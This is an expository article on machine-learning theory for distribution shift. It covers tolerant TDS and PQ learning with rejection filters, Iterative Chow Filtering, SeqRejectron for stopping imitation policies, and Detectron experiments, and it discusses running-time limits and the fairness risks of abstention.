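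| One halfspace, realizable | Gaussian | d^O(log 1/ε) | d^O(log 1/ε) |
| One halfspace, agnostic | Gaussian or random bits | d^Õ(1/ε⁴) | d^Õ(1/ε²) |
| Intersection of ℓ halfspaces, agnostic | Gaussian or random bits | d^Õ(ℓ⁶/ε⁴) | d^Õ(ℓ⁶/ε²) |
| Decision tree of size s, agnostic | Random bits | d^O(log(s/ε)) | d^O(log(s/ε)) |
| Formula of size s and depth ℓ, agnostic | Random bits | d^O(√s·(log(s/ε))^(5ℓ/2)) | d^O(√s·(log(s/ε))^(5ℓ/2)) |

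The TDS running times are the same as those Klivans and colleagues had obtained without tolerance, so tolerance does not increase the exponent. PQ learning is slower for halfspaces because it requires more precision. A halfspace needs sandwiching polynomials of degree about 1/σ². TDS learning can use σ of order ε, while PQ learning needs σ of order εη, which is ε² here. The extra precision slows PQ learning much less for decision trees, because the degree of their sandwiching polynomials grows only with the logarithm of 1/σ.

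At ε = 0.1, 1/ε⁴ is 10,000, so agnostic PQ learning of a halfspace takes d^10,000 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. For d = 10, that is a 1 followed by 10,000 zeros. The exponent for TDS learning is 100. Theorists call both running times polynomial because the exponents don't depend on d, but d^10,000 is smaller than exp(√d) only once d exceeds about 60 billion. For agnostic halfspaces, the theorem therefore establishes how running time grows with the dimension but doesn't provide a usable program.

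The rows for trees and formulas look better but also have limits. With the constants in the proof, a tree with 1,000 leaves at ε = η = 0.1 needs degree 31, which is far too high for 100 input bits. The formula bound helps only if its exponent is below d, because every rule on d bits is already a polynomial of degree d.

Using the geometry of a class can reduce the running time. In their paper on intersections, Klivans and colleagues recover a low-dimensional space that nearly contains the directions of all the boundaries, then search only there. For a fixed number of halfspaces through the origin and a fixed ε, the power of d no longer depends on ε. Their method requires noiseless labels, and each label must make up at least a fraction ε of the training data. It also isn't tolerant. Goel and colleagues expect that their techniques could add tolerance but did not work this out. Other algorithms,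 from 2026, are also faster.

### Results without distribution shift

The same filter gives two results for learning from a single distribution. The first is for testable learning, where the learner gets labelled data and must check whether the inputs follow the assumed distribution D before relying on that assumption. Earlier testers could reject over a tiny deviation. The new one accepts whenever the distance from D is at most θ, and the learner's error is at most 2θ + ε above that of the best rule in the class. A 2025 filter by Klivans and colleagues extended tolerant testing to functions of halfspaces under any fixed log-concave distribution. The second result is for nasty noise at rate ν, where the error is at most 4ν + ε. An error of 2ν is unavoidable, so the bound is within a factor of two of optimal, ignoring ε. The 4ν is the sum of ν from passing from clean to corrupted data, 2ν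 from the points the filter removes, and ν from fitting the polynomial to the rest.

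## How far does this help when real models meet unfamiliar data?

Goel and colleagues motivate their paper with the concern that a model can fail unexpectedly on shifted data, and that people then lose trust in the whole system. The only application they name is health care, for which they cite studies of pneumonia detection in chest X-rays, sepsis prediction and skin cancer diagnosis. Goel's biography for the Algorithmic Learning Theory conference, *Surbhi Goel*, describes the focus of her wider research as "theoretical foundations for safe, reliable, and trustworthy AI". Schmidt Sciences, a science funder, lists her fellowship under "Assurance" in its *Fellows Community*.

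The 2024 paper also warns that abstention may be unfair if the rejected data overlaps heavily with a minority group. The definition of PQ learning allows this, because the rejection rate η is an average over all the training data. With η = 5%, a selector may reject every member of a group that makes up 2% of the training data. If that group makes up 30% of the patients at a new hospital, 30% of the hospital's patients get no prediction, and the guarantee still holds. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against PQ learning in such cases, such as software that guesses gender from photographs and often fails on dark-skinned faces. They would rather collect more diverse training data, or not use machine learning at all.

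### Richer classes of rules

The 2024 theorems require sandwiching polynomials with a small average squared gap. For DNF formulas, the best known polynomials of this kind have a very high degree. Chandrasekaran and colleagues showed in 2026 that a small average gap is enough. The difference matters when the gap is large on a few inputs. For example, a gap of 100 on one input in 10,000, and 0 elsewhere, has an average of 0.01 but an average square of 1.

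Their procedure, Iterative Chow Filtering, first fits a hypothesis h to the training data, with labels written as 0 and 1. It then looks for low-degree polynomials that are too large on the test points that h labels 1, and separately on those that h labels 0, which amounts to weighting each polynomial by h or by 1 − h. The name refers to Chow parameters, which are averages of a rule multiplied by products of coordinates. The loop otherwise works like the 2024 filter's. When it ends, both weighted averages of every nonnegative low-degree polynomial on the kept test points are at most about R times their values in training, where R is of order 1/η.

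This lets the error proof compare h with f directly, so nothing gets squared. The 2024 proof had to compare two polynomials. Suppose h gives label 1 where the true rule f gives 0. The product h·(1 − f) counts these errors. Since p_low never exceeds f, the product is at most h·(1 − p_low), and 1 − p_low is a polynomial that is never negative. So its weighted average on the kept test points is at most about R times its training average. Replacing p_low with f changes the training average by at most the average gap. The same argument with p_up covers the opposite errors.

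For DNF formulas of size s on uniformly random bits, at constant error and rejection rates, the running time falls from d^Õ(√s) to d^O(log² s), which roughly matches what is known for learning DNF formulas without any shift. Quadrupling s from about one million doubles √s but raises log² s by only about a fifth. The new method also gives the first PQ learner for functions of a fixed number of halfspaces under any fixed log-concave training distribution, and it runs in time polynomial in d. These functions include neural networks whose first layer has a fixed number of on-off units. However, the exponent may grow with the number of units, and practical networks have thousands.

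The error bound improves too. Split the joint error λ into λ_train and λ_test, the training and test errors of the rule that achieves it. The new bound is

λ_test + (λ_train + lowest training error in the class)/η + ε.

If a rule is wrong on 0.1% of the training data and 0.1% of the test data, the bound at η = 10% is at most 2.1% plus ε. With the constants in the 2024 proof, it is above 100%.

### A training distribution with a known form

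Iterative Chow Filtering still needs a well-behaved training distribution. Chandrasekaran and colleagues assume hypercontractivity, a condition much like the 2024 paper's tameness. A user could run either filter on photographs or patient records, since the filters need only samples. But the distributions of such data have no known formula, and the proofs that low-degree sandwiching polynomials exist are for specific distributions.

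One could also run the 2024 filter on the numbers in a network's last hidden layer, where the final two-way decision is a halfspace. With 512 such numbers, the filter's matrix has 513 rows at degree 1 and 131,841 at degree 2, which computers can handle. However, the halfspace theorems require that these numbers be Gaussian and that inputs with the same last-layer values have the same true label. A network trained without examples of a disease may well produce the same values for a diseased lung as for a healthy one.

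For halfspaces, Klivans and colleagues avoid the assumption by letting the learner draw Gaussian points and request their labels. The learner then finds the boundary's direction by averaging, much as the 2024 algorithm does with its training data. This works for any training distribution, but it requires someone who can label artificial inputs. A radiologist, for example, could not say whether an image made of Gaussian pixel values shows pneumonia, because it would look like static.

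Goel and colleagues' TDS learner must accept a test set that is close to D. They would like it to accept any test set close to some member of a broad family of well-behaved distributions, but they leave this question open too. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) gives TDS learners that succeed for large classes of test distributions at once, but these learners are not tolerant.

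### When the correct labels change

Suppose a new law changes the correct label for 10% of images, but the images still come from the same distribution. The filter removes almost nothing, and a TDS learner accepts the test set even though the old model is now wrong on 10% of it.

This is consistent with the theorems. On each affected image, any single rule is wrong either before or after the change, so the joint error λ is at least 10%. The error bounds include λ, but the learner can't measure it from unlabelled images, so the user gets no warning. The 2026 bound includes the change only once. If the old rule fits the training data perfectly, λ_train is 0 and λ_test is 10%, so the bound is 10% plus ε. The 2024 bound divides all of λ by η, so at η = 10% it reaches 100% before constants.

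Labels from after the change would expose the problem quickly, since a random sample of 100 images should contain about ten errors. Without new labels, even methods that estimate test error directly have to assume that the rule is fixed. Adil and Blasiok (2026), in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, estimate the test average of any bounded function using its values on training inputs together with unlabelled test inputs. If the function is 1 where a hypothesis errs and 0 elsewhere, this average is the hypothesis's test error, but the values from training are out of date if the rule changes.

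### Test inputs in advance

The filter needs a sample of test inputs before the model answers. Goldwasser and colleagues note that some applications process inputs in batches anyway, and that a late warning can still be useful. For example, a site could check its image classifier once a day and send rejected images to human reviewers. A cluster of unusual lung scans could reveal a new disease even after doctors have read the scans.

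Once trained, the selector judges new inputs one by one, but its guarantee covers only the test distribution that supplied the sample. If the inputs shift again, the guarantee requires a new sample. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, handle a single new input by substituting it for one input in a stored test batch and rerunning their algorithm. They also replace the limit on rejections with a fixed penalty for each abstention. If an error counts as 1, an abstention counts as 0.1, and the total variation distance between D and D′ is 0.3, the expected loss per input is at most 0.03, plus a term that shrinks roughly like 1/n. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time for linear regression, but for classification it needs the same intractable best-fit subroutine as Rejectron.

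Goel and Shetty had studied abstention with Steve Hanneke and Shay Moran in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, where inputs arrive one at a time.

In theory, the 2024 filter also needs a very large test sample. Its threshold step removes a group of points only if the group exceeds a safety margin for sampling error. In 10 dimensions, with degree 1, α = 1 and ε = 0.1, no group can exceed it until the test set has more than 10¹⁹ points. Proofs often use looser constants than necessary, and a practical version would use a much smaller margin, but it would lose the proved guarantee.

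### Stopping in the middle of a task

A robot or a self-driving car makes a chain of decisions, and each one affects what it sees next. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Jonathan Pei and James Wang extend PQ learning to this setting. Their learner imitates an expert. In the training environment, it sees the situations the expert met and the actions the expert took. In the test environment, where the same actions may have different effects, it sees only the situations, much as dashcam footage shows the road but not the steering commands. The learner must rarely stop in the training environment, and it must perform nearly as well as the expert in the test environment until it stops.

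The algorithm, SeqRejectron, chooses a base policy that agrees with the expert in every training demonstration. It also chooses a few validator policies that agree with all the demonstrations but may differ elsewhere. The agent follows the base policy as long as every validator would take the same action, and stops at the first disagreement.

A few validators are enough even though the expert is unknown. Suppose we draw 20 policies at random from the same distribution over the candidates. On any test run, the chance that one particular policy departs from the base policy before all the others is at most 1 in 20. If we use the other 19 as validators, they stop the agent in time with probability at least 95%. A game-theoretic argument extends this to show that a single way of drawing validators works against every candidate policy, including the expert.

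For deterministic policies, the number of demonstrations needed is Õ(log|Π|/ε²), where |Π| is the number of candidate policies and ε is measured relative to the largest possible cost of a run. This formula has no separate term for the number of steps in a task, whereas applying Rejectron at each step would multiply the requirement by the square of that number, or by a million for a 1,000-step task. But log|Π| is large for neural networks. A network with a million 32-bit weights can represent up to 2^32,000,000 policies, so at ε = 0.1 the formula gives about 2.2 billion demonstrations, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

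Goel, Pei and Wang illustrate the idea with a car that has learned to drive only on dry, sunny roads and then meets a blizzard. An ordinary imitator might attempt a normal turn and crash, while theirs would pull over. But the theorem applies only if the learner already has footage of the expert driving in blizzards, so it doesn't cover weather that nobody has recorded. The basic guarantee also doesn't account for what happens after the car stops. In a second version, the expert takes control and the guarantee accounts for the whole trip, including the danger of handing over a car that is already skidding.

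Goel and co-authors tried a simplified version on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing task, with a neural network as the expert. Training runs had no wind, and test runs had wind and a stronger initial push. Each of 20 trials used 30 training runs, 30 unlabelled test runs and three validators. As they loosened the stopping threshold, handovers quickly fell to almost zero in the windless environment but fell much more slowly in the wind. Some thresholds therefore detected the change in conditions with few false alarms. The theorem doesn't cover the simplified version, because it picks its validators by a heuristic.

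### Experiments on trained classifiers

The 2024 paper reports no experiments. Goldwasser and colleagues ran small ones in 2020 on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. They trained a random forest and a small neural network on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters. Each of their two test sets had 48,000 images, half of them ordinary lower-case letters. In the first set, the other half were capitals. For the second, they found one misclassified image of each letter and added 3,000 near-copies of it, each with one pixel slightly changed.

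The experiment used a single round of a simpler variant of Rejectron, which trains a second classifier to tell training images from test images and abstains on the images that look most like test images. With a suitable cut-off, it rejected few ordinary letters and made few errors on the test images it answered. A user without test labels would have to choose the cut-off from the rejection rates alone.

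For comparison, they ran SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns from training data alone when to abstain. It did well on the set with capitals, rejecting 46% of the images and getting 0.8% of its answers wrong. On the set with near-copies, it rejected only 24%, and the reported error rate was 77%. (This can't be the share of all answers that were wrong, which would be about 66% even if SelectiveNet got every near-copy wrong. The figure may refer to the near-copies alone.) SelectiveNet judges each image separately, so it can't detect that the same image keeps coming back.

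Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, adapted Rejectron to larger models. Rejectron prioritizes training examples by copying each one many times, which would mean about 3.1 billion examples for the EMNIST images. Their test, Detectron, instead gives the test points such small weights that disagreeing on all of them counts for less than agreeing on one more training example. It trains up to five new classifiers to match the deployed model on training data and contradict it on a batch of test inputs. It repeats this on 100 fresh batches from the training distribution and raises an alarm if the result for the test batch is more extreme than the results for 95% of those batches.

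The table shows how often Detectron detected a real shift at a 5% false alarm rate. The figures are for the variant that measures the uncertainty of the classifiers' combined predictions. The "best rival" is the strongest of seven other methods in each case.

| Data | Detectron, 10 inputs | Best rival, 10 inputs | Detectron, 50 inputs | Best rival, 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (everyday objects, newly collected photos) | 35% | 33% | 92% | 74% |
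| Camelyon17 (tissue slides from other hospitals) | 97% | 42% | 100% | 89% |
| UCI Heart Disease (patient records from other health systems) | 45% | 15% | 100% | 98% |

Like a TDS learner, Detectron tests a whole batch at once, but it doesn't bound the model's error when it raises no alarm. With ten CIFAR-10.1 images, it missed the shift about two-thirds of the time. An alarm can also harm the people in the new data. Ginsberg and colleagues trained a model on light-skinned celebrities, and Detectron quickly raised an alarm on photographs of people with darker skin. They warn that if such alarms stop a hospital from using a model, patients there may get worse care, and that the test does not excuse failing to collect more diverse data.

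*Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) uses Detectron to detect harmful shifts because it needs little tuning and works well with fewer than 100 inputs. No test of the 2024 filter itself on a trained network seems to have been published in 2025 or 2026.
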